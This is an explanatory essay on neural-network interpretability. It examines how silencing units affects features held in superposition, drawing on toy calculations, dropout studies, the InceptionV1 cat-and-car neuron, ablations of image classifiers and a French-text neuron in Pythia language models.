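With 1,000 units and feature directions chosen at random, a feature has on average 0.1 percent of its squared length on a given unit. Half of the features have less than about 0.045 percent there, and one in twenty has more than 0.38 percent. Even among 10,000 features, the feature most affected by silencing that unit would typically lose only about 1.5 percent of its signal.

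Removing a feature that points in a random direction requires silencing many units, even if you choose the ones that contribute most to it. About 124 of the 1,000 units hold half of the direction's squared length, so silencing them halves the feature. Every unrelated feature also loses about 12 percent on average. Silencing one unit is enough to remove a basis-aligned feature completely, and it leaves perpendicular features unchanged.

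Now silence units at random, each with probability p, independently of the others. The surviving fraction of feature i is 1 − p on average, and its variance is

p(1 − p) Σₖ wᵢₖ⁴

The sum of fourth powers measures how concentrated a feature is. It is 1 for a feature on a single unit and 1/m for one spread equally over all m units, so its inverse acts as an effective number of units. For a random direction in 1,000 dimensions, the sum is about 0.003, which corresponds to about 333 units. If each unit is silenced with probability p = 0.3, such a feature keeps 70 percent of its signal on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. A feature on a single unit also keeps 70 percent on average, but in any one trial it keeps either all of its signal or none.

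Interference falls by less than the signal. The damaged layer resembles a random code in 700 dimensions, where random overlaps are about 20 percent larger relative to the signal than in 1,000 dimensions. If the layer was already close to the limit of how many features it could separate, this increase in relative interference would cause more problems than the weaker signal.

LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, following the philosopher Tim van Gelder, says that distributed codes resist damage because they use many units for each item. This agrees with the formula, which doesn't include the number of features.

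### Scaling, thresholding and other damage

Some operations affect all features equally. Multiplying every unit by 0.7 reduces each feature to 70 percent of its original strength, whatever its direction, and scales the interference by the same factor. The ratio of signal to interference therefore stays the same, and a later layer could undo the scaling by multiplying its input weights by 1/0.7.

Thresholding affects features far less evenly. Suppose it sets every activation smaller than 0.2 to zero. A feature of strength 1 spread equally over 100 units contributes 0.1 to each, since 100 × 0.1² = 1, so it disappears entirely if nothing else is active. A feature of strength 1 on a single unit is unchanged. At strength 3, the spread-out feature contributes 0.3 to each unit and is also unchanged, so the loss depends on the feature's strength on a given input as well as on its direction.

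How much of a feature survives also depends on which other features are present. If another feature adds 0.15 to half of those 100 units, their activations rise to 0.25 and survive, so the first feature, at strength 1, keeps half of its signal. In a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), Michael Jordan describes a similar effect called subthreshold summation, in which two stimuli that produce no response separately produce one together. Jordan says the benefit is noise suppression, because the system ignores small random inputs. In a spread-out code, though, a small activation may be a real part of a feature.

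Thresholding can preserve more of a feature's signal than silencing the same number of units at random, because it spares the units with the largest shares of the signal. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions at strength 5 has typical entries of about 0.16. The cutoff of 0.2 then silences about 79 percent of the units, but the feature keeps around 66 percent of its signal, compared with 21 percent under random silencing. This advantage shrinks when many features are present at once, since the largest activations no longer mark the largest shares of any one feature.

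Psychologists who use networks to model brain damage have used a similar range of operations. The survey *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) lists removing units or connections, scaling weights, and adding noise to weights or activations. By the arithmetic above, these can't be interchangeable, because two networks can have the same average loss per feature when one is missing a feature and the other is missing none.

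### Damage to distributed representations in 1986

*Distributed Representations* by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, another chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, applies the argument to items such as words, where each unit is part of the patterns for many items.

One experiment used a small network that learned the meanings of 20 three-letter words. It had 30 units for the letters, 20 intermediate units and 30 units for elements of meaning. Meanings were assigned at random, with each element having a 20 percent chance of belonging to a given word. After long training, the network produced the right meaning 99.9 percent of the time. Removing any one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, and no single word disappeared. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning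 of another word.

This network had as many intermediate units as words, so it did not need superposition. If each word had its own unit, losing one unit would have removed a twentieth of the vocabulary. The distributed version failed on only 1.4 percent of tests, partly because the meaning units also connect to each other and tend to settle into a familiar pattern, which corrects small errors. The same connections explain the swapped words, because the network may settle on a similar but wrong meaning when the input is too weak or ambiguous. Hinton and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which people with brain damage may read PEACH as APRICOT.

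Their chapter also analyzes a simpler design that can have more words than intermediate units. Each intermediate unit responds to a set of w words and sends input to every element of meaning that any of those words has. An element becomes active only if every active intermediate unit supports it. A correct element always passes this test. If each word activates u units, and each element belongs to a fraction p of all words, a wrong element passes with probability

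(1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

With w = 40, u = 10 and p = 0.01, there are four times as many words as intermediate units, and the probability that a word activates a given false element of meaning is 0.000013. Silencing one of the word's ten units roughly triples that probability, to 0.00004. With 1,000 possible elements, the expected number of false elements for that word rises from about 0.013 to 0.04. The word keeps all of its correct meaning, so the only damage is this increase in false elements.

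This mild effect depends on a threshold that adjusts to the number of active intermediate units. If the threshold stayed fixed at just under ten, losing one unit would erase the meaning of every word that used it. Hinton and colleagues note a similar problem when connections are missing and suggest lowering the threshold, though this produces more false elements.

When the researchers added noise to every connection of the intermediate units in a network trained to match spellings with meanings, accuracy fell from 99.3 to 64.3 percent. During retraining, accuracy rose much faster than it had from the same level during the original training. Words left out of the retraining improved too, even though the pairings of spellings and meanings were random. Each connection helped to store many words, so correcting it for some words also removed noise that affected the others. The researchers regard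 this recovery as a sign of a distributed representation, since a network with a separate unit for each word wouldn't show it. Retraining after an ablation could therefore restore something that wasn't in the retraining data.

Jordan's chapter supplies the algebra for describing the same damage in terms of units or of features. If a matrix W acts on the unit activations, and the columns of a matrix Y are the feature directions, then the matrix that acts on the feature values is Y⁻¹WY. For the French and dogs example, zeroing the first unit gives

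W = [0 0; 0 1] and Y⁻¹WY = [0.5 0.5; 0.5 0.5]

with a semicolon separating the two rows. At the level of units this is a clean deletion, and at the level of features it is a mixture. With more features than units, Y has no inverse, so no such matrix describes the damage for every combination of feature values.

Jordan refers readers to Smolensky's chapter in the second volume for a full discussion of the choice of basis. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) calls the level of concepts conceptual and the level of unit activities subconceptual. Silencing a unit is simple only at the subconceptual level. To know what it does to concepts, we need to know the directions that represent them.

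### Training with dropout

Dropout silences random units throughout training to reduce overfitting, so we might expect the network to learn a code that tolerates their loss. According to *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), the original 2014 method uses all the units after training, with scaled-down weights.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat dropout as noise in a communication channel. If a layer has information capacity C and its code has no redundancy, each dropout layer erases a fraction D of the remaining information, leaving C(1 − D)ᴺ after N layers. A redundant code can correct the errors at every layer and keep about C(1 − D). With D = 0.2 and ten layers, 11 percent of C remains without redundancy, compared with about 80 percent with it. They trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its own input, and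 found that information about the input did not show the exponential decay across layers expected without error correction.

Marshall and Kirchner also measured how a layer's activation variance is distributed over perpendicular directions. In a redundant code, a few directions carry most of the variance. Networks trained with more dropout generally had variance concentrated in this way, and random projections of their activations retained more information about the input. They conclude that dropout favors spreading features over neurons and discourages neurons with a single function.

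The measurements support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. The distribution of variance stays the same when the activations are rotated, so it can't show whether features line up with units. A network could also become redundant by making several copies of each single-function neuron.

The share formula shows that copies can be enough. Suppose that surviving units are scaled up by 1/(1 − p) to keep the readings right on average, and that feature i alone is present at strength 1. The squared errors that dropout adds, summed over the readings of all features, have the expected total

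p/(1 − p) × Σₖ wᵢₖ²Lₖ

where Lₖ is the sum of all features' shares on unit k. With 20 features on 20 of a layer's 100 units, one each, and p = 0.3, the total is 0.43. If each feature instead has five units to itself, the total falls to 0.086. Spreading 20 perpendicular features evenly over all 100 units also gives 0.086, so the linear calculation provides no reason to prefer mixed neurons to dedicated groups. Mixing does turn one possible large error into many small ones, which a later ReLU with a negative bias may be able to remove.

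When all units carry the same load, the total is p/(1 − p) × n/m, which grows with the number of features. Dropout should therefore penalize packing many features into a layer. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports an experiment that fits this prediction. Networks with hidden layers of 16 to 128 units had to determine whether each of three groups of four bits had an odd or even number of active bits. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the measured number of effective features fell steadily, by up to half, and the drop was sharpest in the narrow networks.

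The proposed explanation is that redundant copies use up capacity, so the network drops its less essential features. The difference between narrow and wide layers supports this, although the tasks were very small and the experiment didn't trace which features disappeared. If the explanation is right, dropout can make features more spread out while reducing superposition. Other kinds of noise may act differently. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also cause accidental polysemanticity.

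### Limits of the calculation

The shares describe a linear reading, but the next step in a network is usually nonlinear. In the pentagon with feature 1 along unit 1, we can add a bias of −0.31 to each reading and apply a ReLU. When feature 2 is present alone at strength 1, silencing unit 1 then lowers its reading from 0.69 to 0.60, a loss of 14 percent. When feature 3 is present alone at the same strength, its reading falls from 0.69 to 0.04, a loss of 95 percent, although its share on the unit was only 65.5 percent. The false reading of feature 2 in that case rises from 0 to 0.25.

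A nonlinear step can also hide damage. Jordan describes output functions that level off at a maximum, where a reading well into the flat part can lose much of its strength with little effect on the output. The final choice of a word or an image label depends on which option scores highest, so a moderate loss may change the choice on only a few inputs.

The shares are hard to measure when features tend to occur together. Zeroing unit k changes the reading of feature j by −wⱼₖhₖ, and hₖ includes contributions from every feature present. If features 2 and 3 of the pentagon are both present at strength 1, both readings start at 1.31. Silencing unit 1 raises feature 2's reading by 12 percent and lowers feature 3's by 31 percent. If the two features always occurred together in the test data, an experimenter would find a gain and a modest loss, even though the shares are 9.5 and 65.5 percent. Measuring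 a share correctly requires inputs in which one feature varies while the others stay fixed. Such inputs are easy to arrange in a toy network but hard to arrange in natural text.

Finally, the calculation covers only the layer where the damage occurs. Later layers receive the altered activations and may make up for part of the loss, as the meaning units did in the 1986 network. A small change in the output can therefore mean either that the unit held little of the feature, or that it held much of it and the rest of the network compensated.

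## Deleting single units from image networks

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It is a convolutional network, so each unit applies one small set of weights at every position in the picture and outputs a grid of activations. Silencing a unit in such a network normally means setting its whole grid to zero.

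### The cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes it as activating for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and treats the cats and the cars as unrelated.

The neuron alone was weak evidence for superposition, since features can share a neuron without outnumbering the dimensions. A circuit in the same network seemed to be stronger evidence. Chris Olah and Cammarata found it in 2019 and published it the next year as an example of superposition. In it, a neuron that detects cars feeds into a set of later neurons that looked like dog detectors. They inferred that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across units that mainly detected dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same part of a picture, so the overlap would do little harm, and a later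 neuron with the right weights on the whole set could recover the car.

If they were right, silencing one of the dog neurons would remove that unit's share of the car feature along with some of the evidence for dogs. Silencing 4e:55 would make the network worse at recognizing both cats and cars.

The examples also suggested that features are grouped on a neuron almost arbitrarily, because countless pairs of things rarely occur together. If so, inspecting neurons would tell you little until a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, had separated the features. Cammarata writes that this evidence convinced much of the field, including him.

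### Cammarata's re-reading

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata rejects both interpretations and now argues that 4e:55 detects a sharp V shape that opens outward. According to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), fox faces, rising flames and jets of water also activate it strongly, while rounded shapes suppress it. Gao's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), another Chinese account of the essay, gives round faces, balls and wheels as examples of shapes that suppress it.

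Knowing what suppresses a neuron makes a description of it easier to test. For instance, a round-faced cat should activate a cat detector but not a V detector. However, the suppressing images are only evidence about the neuron's input weights. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so the neuron sends later layers the same zero for a wheel as for any other shape that doesn't activate it.

Cammarata blames the original mistake partly on feature visualization, a method that builds a picture by repeatedly changing its pixels to increase a neuron's activation. Gao explains that because the training photographs contain many cats and dogs, the procedure added whiskers and fur that the neuron didn't need. Cammarata's team adjusted the procedure to keep activations close to those that real photographs produce.

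Visualizations of the supposed dog neurons had the same fault. The team used AI agents to trace signals through the circuit and ablate parts of it, and concluded that these neurons detect left-right symmetrical objects facing the camera, such as the front of a car or a dog looking into the lens. The neurons send signals to the circuits that classify cars and to those that classify dogs.

The strongest part of the re-reading is Cammarata's report that nothing later in the network reads the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to encode the car. A probe could probably pick out cars from the activations of the dog neurons, but that wouldn't show that the network uses them to represent cars. The kind of superposition that Olah and Cammarata proposed requires a later neuron whose weights match the pattern written by the car detector. Cammarata adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published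 a second such circuit. The field had therefore drawn a general conclusion about trained networks from a single circuit, though the results from toy models never depended on that circuit.

Silencing neuron 4e:55 would not easily show what it does. The network would lose evidence for both cat faces and car fronts whether the neuron detects V shapes or stores two unrelated features. Distinguishing these possibilities would require testing unusual pictures. Silencing a V detector should also affect the network's responses to flames and foxes, but not to round-faced cats.

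### What retraining shows about the original network

According to Gao, researchers once thought they could understand about 5 percent of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the architecture that made the later layers "overflow", and to weak tools that made the result look worse than it was. He reports that when he trained a network with a more modern architecture, on the same data and at the same model size, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. DeepTech says the newer architecture was ConvNeXt, which has residual connections that let information bypass a layer.

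This is good evidence against the simplest explanation based on scarcity. If unrelated features had to share neurons because there were too few neurons for the features in the photographs, a network of the same size trained on the same photographs should have had the same problem. But the new network may arrive at the same labels using different features, so its clean last layer doesn't show what a particular neuron did in the 2014 model.

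The change of architecture may also have reduced the crowding of features. Without residual connections, a layer has to pass on everything that later layers need. Residual connections carry some of that information around the layer, so it may have fewer features to represent, and the superposition hypothesis also predicts cleaner neurons in that case. The last layer is also a good place to look for clean neurons. In InceptionV1 it has 1,024 units and supplies the evidence for 1,000 classes, so there is room for about one unit per class.

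Cammarata's more direct evidence comes from retraining the original architecture, which again produced messy deep layers. He followed the least interpretable neurons he could find and reports that they were starting to detect sensible extensions of what they already detected. He calls this recursive generalization, in which a neuron begins with a narrow function and acquires related ones.

Gao illustrates the idea with a neuron that first detects rapeseed flowers. The neuron might then start responding to other yellow things because of their color, to round objects because of their shape, to dogs in a flower field because of the setting, and eventually to broccoli. Anyone who saw only its responses to rapeseed and broccoli would call it polysemantic.

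Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which things share a neuron. Under superposition, features that rarely occur together interfere least, so they are the most likely to share one, whatever they mean. The accidental sharing that Lecomte and colleagues described should also produce arbitrary pairs. Recursive generalization predicts that a chain of similarities connects the things that share a neuron.

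Because three or four steps can connect almost anything, a fair test would search equally hard for chains between things that activate the same neuron and between things that activate different neurons, with judges who don't know which are which. Another check is whether each new response appears during training after the one it grew from, as it should. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow during training and the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

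He also trained versions of the modern network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in smaller versions, but was replaced by many neurons for specific cars as the network grew. DeepTech describes a more extreme test on InceptionV1, in which he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Neurons for curves at particular angles were replaced by neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed rings, rather than by neurons for random mixtures of unrelated things.

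Learning coarser concepts is a real alternative to superposition because it discards information that superposition would keep. Later layers can't recover a curve's angle from a neuron that responds equally to curves at every angle, whereas they could recover it from the pattern across several neurons if features for different angles were in superposition.

Coarser concepts would have helped the toy networks little, since their features were independent and training penalized errors on each one separately. In photographs, curves at neighboring angles look alike and often belong to the same kinds of object, so treating them as one adds less error. Still, describing what each of the ten neurons responds to doesn't show that the finer information is gone. Researchers would also have to check whether the ten activations together still reveal a curve's angle, and whether later layers use it. The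 neurons in the toy absolute-value network also seemed to have a single function if you looked only at their strongest activations.

### Evidence that InceptionV1 contains both kinds of feature

*Curve Detectors* reports that, even in the original InceptionV1, the early-layer neurons that detect curves are not polysemantic and together span all orientations. The researchers sorted dataset images by how strongly they activated these neurons, and concluded that any second function would have to be rare and that weak activations for edges and angles were a natural by-product of detecting curves.

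*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on the early layers found additional curve detectors, which filled gaps left by individual neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with more uniform responses. If the directions they found are features of the network, then some of InceptionV1's features lie along single units and others are spread over several.

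The additional curve detectors are not conclusive evidence, because the angle of a curve varies continuously. A curve halfway between the preferred angles of two neurons will partly activate both, and a sparse autoencoder could give that combination its own direction even if the network uses only the two neurons. Shi and colleagues warn that these autoencoders can score well while splitting one of the network's features into several. The polysemantic neurons are stronger evidence against the claim that each neuron already represents a single feature, although separating their responses into parts doesn't show that later layers use those parts separately.

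The published replies to Cammarata mostly address his broader optimism about understanding AI models. Several appear in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also objects that the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

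These replies do not affect the re-reading of the car circuit. Nanda's complaint about "readable" does apply to the retrained networks, because the 99 percent figure depends on what counts as an interpretation. Cammarata acknowledges that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. Deleting neurons addresses that question more directly than looking at the pictures that activate them.

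### Selective units and average performance

You might expect a network to depend most on the units with the clearest functions. Morcos and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a version of this idea using a score for how strongly a unit prefers one class of images:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes. The score is 0 if the unit is equally active on every class and 1 if it is active on only one.

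They set individual units to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to raise the loss less. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the large photograph collection also used for InceptionV1, deleting highly selective units raised the loss no more than deleting others.

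Morcos and colleagues suggested that good performance may not require selective units. That doesn't mean features are spread across units, because a unit can carry exactly one feature and still have a low selectivity score. Six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are animals. A unit that responds equally to all six and to nothing else would match the feature "animal" exactly, but its selectivity would be only 0.29. A V detector that responds to cats, foxes and cars would also score lower than a detector for just one of them. The researchers note that they studied selectivity for classes, not for features in general.

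Measuring damage by the total loss also makes selective units look unimportant. In a ten-class dataset with equal classes, a unit that serves one class mainly affects 10% of the images, while the animal unit affects 60%. The negative correlation could therefore appear even if every feature had its own unit.

Their experiments on memorization are more suggestive of overlapping features. They shuffled some or all of the training labels, which forces a network to memorize individual images, and then silenced more and more units in random order. Accuracy fell sooner in the networks that had memorized more. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood deletion better than the five that did worst.

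Morcos and colleagues explain this by capacity: a network that memorizes its training data uses more of its directions, so deleting random units is more likely to disrupt one that matters for its output. Overlap between features could also contribute, because deleting random units increases interference relative to the signal, and a layer with more overlap can tolerate less added interference. The experiments didn't measure overlap, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

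Dropout protected the memorizing networks only up to the fraction of units silenced during training. Beyond that point, they were much more sensitive to deletion than networks trained on the correct labels. The proposed reason is that a network makes just enough copies of its information to withstand the dropout used in training.

Batch normalization, by contrast, made networks more robust to deletion. It rescales each unit's activations using their average and spread over a group of training examples. It also made units less selective, although they contained more information about class overall. Since a common training technique can change how information is distributed over units, it is plausible that Cammarata's architecture changes did too.

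### Training units to be more or less selective

Deletion can only show what a trained network relies on, not whether it needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that this limitation may explain why studies of single-unit deletion disagree. One study they review found that selectivity had little effect when units were deleted one at a time, but helped when they were deleted cumulatively. Redundancy could produce that pattern, because if two units carry the same feature, the network may hardly change until both are gone.

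Ukita (2018), also covered in the review, found that deleting units highly selective for the orientation of lines and edges impaired classification more than deleting less selective ones. This is the opposite of the result for class selectivity in CIFAR-10, and is another reason not to treat class selectivity as a stand-in for having a clear function.

Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalized the average selectivity of the units. Penalizing selectivity raised the test accuracy of one network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, by more than 2 percent. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. When they reduced it almost to zero, accuracy fell by about 2 percent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every model and dataset they tried.

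The near-zero result is more informative about spread features than the deletions are. Even the imaginary animal unit scores 0.29, so a network whose units all score close to zero can't have many units like it. It has to classify images by combining small differences across many units. Training can therefore produce a good classifier in which information about class is widely spread. But selectivity emerges in ordinary training, which suggests that networks trained without the penalty don't usually spread the information so widely.

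### Damage to one class among hundreds

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the deletions but measured accuracy for each class separately. Their main example is a unit that responds to beds, in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, which they had trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Setting the unit's weights and bias to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

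Overall accuracy barely reflects this because each class contributes so little to it. With 365 equally common classes, a drop of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. Even if a deletion took the network from always recognizing a class to never recognizing it, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points. An overall drop of 0.2 points could come from a large loss in one class or from a loss of 0.2 points in every class, as you might expect from deleting a tiny part of many features.

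Gains in some classes can also hide losses in others. When the network stops mistaking other rooms for bedrooms, accuracy for those rooms may rise. Zhou and colleagues found small gains in some classes after most deletions, though those classes had no obvious relation to the deleted unit.

Deleting a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. More than half of the units in that layer, when deleted individually, lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class, while overall accuracy fell by less than 1 point.

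Among 365 classes, some will always show large drops by chance, so a large drop matters only if chance is unlikely to explain it. The researchers tested 200 images per class, so a drop of 10 points means a net loss of 20 images. If a deletion only shuffled errors at random, making as many images right as wrong, about 45 of the 200 images in a typical class would have to change for the worst class to lose 20. It is hard to believe that a deletion with so little effect on overall accuracy would change so many. Chance is harder to rule out for their networks trained on ImageNet, because with only 50 test images per class, random changes to two or three images per class could produce a worst drop of 10 points.

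Measuring damage by class also largely resolves the conflict with Morcos and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that deleting more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it does more damage to the class it affects most. The second pattern was weaker for units that matched a visual concept, such as a type of object, presumably because one object can help to identify many kinds of place. Leavitt and Morcos point out that the class damaged by deleting a unit is not always the one the unit prefers.

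These results fit the idea that features lie mostly along single units better than the idea that they are spread evenly over a layer. If every feature pointed in a random direction, deleting one of the layer's 256 units would remove an average of 0.4 percent of each feature, and large losses confined to a few related classes would be surprising. Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which unit directions matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did.

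But we can't infer the unit's share of a feature from the size of the drop in accuracy. A bedroom also has lamps, curtains and wardrobes, so the network might still recognize most bedrooms after losing "bed" completely. Or the unit might have held only a third of "bed", and the 15 percent of bedrooms that the network stopped recognizing might have been borderline cases. To measure the share, you would need to know how much evidence of beds remains in the other units.

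### Removing small groups of units

Deleting several units gives a better idea of how widely information about a class is spread. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. On average, accuracy for the class fell by about 28 points after five deletions and by more than 40 points after ten. For some classes, accuracy was very low after 10 to 15 deletions. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

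The contrast with random deletion is limited evidence against spread features, because even evenly spread features would survive the random loss of ten units in 256. The number of units in the targeted deletion is more informative. If a feature lay in a random direction, the ten units with the largest shares would hold about 23 percent of it. Losing that much of the evidence could conceivably lower accuracy by 40 points if the network had classified many images correctly by only a small margin, so this experiment alone doesn't rule out spread features.

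Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, deleted units from a 512-unit layer of VGG-16, a larger network trained on the same kinds of place. For each class, they deleted either the units most important for recognizing it or all the others. They then measured how accurately the network could tell that class from the rest, where guessing would score 50 percent.

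Deleting the four most important units for ski resorts reduced this accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, and deleting the 20 most important reduced it to 53.5 percent. Accuracy across all classes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. Keeping those 20 units and deleting the other 492 left accuracy for ski resorts at 77.7 percent but reduced accuracy across all classes to 2.1 percent.

A random direction can't easily explain both halves of this result. The top 20 units would hold about 23 percent of it, and the other 492 would hold 77 percent. If the 77 percent were too weak to identify a ski resort, the 23 percent should have been weaker still. The comparison is imperfect because deleting 492 units also removes evidence for competing classes. Even so, the evidence for ski resorts seems to be concentrated in a few percent of the layer's units. It is spread over more than one unit, but a ski resort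 also has more than one feature, and different units may detect different parts of the scene.

For the same reason, experiments on classifiers can't settle how single features are stored. The final label combines many features, and the network may still recognize a class after losing one of them. Bau and colleagues avoided part of this problem by also studying a network that generates pictures, where they could measure how much of an object appeared in the output.

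In a generator of outdoor church scenes, some units were active where trees appeared. Silencing 20 of them removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the generator filled the space with plausible content, such as the parts of a building that the trees had hidden. Switching on units associated with doors added a door when the chosen location was on a building, but usually not when it was in the sky, so the effect of a unit depended on how later layers processed its surroundings.

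The remaining trees may have survived because other units also carried part of the feature, or because later layers restored some of it from the rest of the scene. In either case, a small group of units had a large and specific effect on one kind of object, but no single unit was equivalent to that object.

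## A French-text neuron in language models of different sizes

Language models allow a narrower test than image classifiers, because researchers can sort text by a single property, such as being in French. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that indicate such properties in seven sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models trained on the same data, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then silenced some of the neurons they found.

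### Sparse probing

Sparse probing looks for the neurons that carry a property by limiting a probe to k neurons in a layer. A probe that can use the whole layer doesn't show which ones carry it. The researchers label examples, choose the k neurons and train the probe, a linear classifier, on their activations alone. They test it on new examples, then repeat the process for other layers and values of k. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, the probe receives each neuron's average activation over the passage.

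Trying every possible set of neurons usually takes too long, so researchers use shortcuts to choose them. The simplest is to pick the neurons whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the property. This did about as well as a much slower search for the best possible set. Averaged over models and properties, the best single neuron had an F1 score of 0.83 and the best eight scored 0.89, where 1 would mean no missed examples and no false alarms. Eight neurons picked at random scored 0.76, so for most properties, many neurons carry some information.

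Sparse probing selects the smallest set of neurons that works, so it can leave out neurons that duplicate one already in the set. Finding one French neuron therefore doesn't show that the model has only one.

### Compound words in the early layers

Gurnee and colleagues probed the early layers for 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", each made up of two tokens. Positive examples ended with the compound word, and negative examples contained only one half of it. Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant".

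Three neurons in one layer all responded to the phrase "social security" but otherwise responded to different things. The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed.

As an invented example, suppose each of three neurons has an activation of 1 after "social security" and 1.5 after certain other phrases, which differ for each neuron. No single neuron identifies "social security", because each is more active after something else. But their sum is 3 after "social security" and at most 1.5 after any other phrase, so a later neuron with a threshold of 2.25 responds only to "social security". If we silence one of the three neurons, the sum after "social security" falls to 2. This is still higher than for any other phrase, but it is below the threshold, so the later neuron no longer responds.

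Features that detect compound words are unusually well suited to sharing neurons because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two of these features never occur together.

The example is good evidence that several polysemantic neurons together can identify a feature that none of them identifies alone. It doesn't show that the layer has more features than neurons. The researchers probed for 21 phrases in layers with thousands of neurons, and they could have found the same result in a layer with fewer features than neurons if the features' directions didn't align with individual neurons.

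Gurnee and colleagues offer two arguments against that alternative. First, single neurons predicted the compound words better than random combinations of neurons did, so the features are at least partly aligned with the units. Second, internet text contains vastly more names, phrases and facts than a model has neurons. They estimate that GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. This is plausible, but one layer need not have a separate direction for everything the model stores information about.

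They also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases. A simple model of features packed into too few dimensions predicts this pattern, though they acknowledge it could have another cause. None of this evidence comes from silencing the three neurons. An observer can read "social security" from their sum, but we don't know whether a later layer does so. Some of the "unrelated" phrases might also be related through what the neuron adds to the output, as with the "John" neuron described earlier.

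### Silencing the French neuron

In the middle layers, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues used probes to find what they call context neurons, which are active across most of a passage of one kind and nearly inactive elsewhere. One responds to French text and another to US patent documents. A third, in the one-billion-parameter model, responds to the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages.

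These neurons seem to have a single function, although the researchers stress that this is very hard to prove. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and some code neurons do not respond to comments inside code. A neuron could have a second function so rare that it would not show up in a random sample of text.

To see what the neurons do, the researchers set one neuron at a time to zero on every token and measured the change in the model's loss. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Silencing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2 percent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed.

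If the smaller model's loss on French were 3, for example, an 8 percent increase would reduce the probability of the correct token by about a fifth on average. If the larger model's loss were 2, a 0.2 percent increase would reduce that probability by 0.4 percent.

Both percentages are averages per French sequence. The French text that the paper describes comes from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, so the results may not hold for novels or online chat. The researchers also warn that all of this text is similar in style and topic, so a probe trained on it could detect the style or topic instead of the language.

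Setting the French neuron to zero in the middle of a French passage gives later layers the signal they would normally receive from text that isn't French. Pythia uses a smooth relative of ReLU, so an inactive neuron's output is close to zero, and this neuron is mostly inactive on text in other languages. Part of the 8 percent may therefore be what Li and Janson call spoofing. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zeroing a group of neurons led to completely different conclusions about them than resampling did.

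The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons as the smaller one, and silencing its French neuron had an effect 40 times smaller. This would make sense if each neuron mattered less in larger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend. We also don't know whether the two French neurons play equivalent roles.

### Detecting a language and depending on the detector

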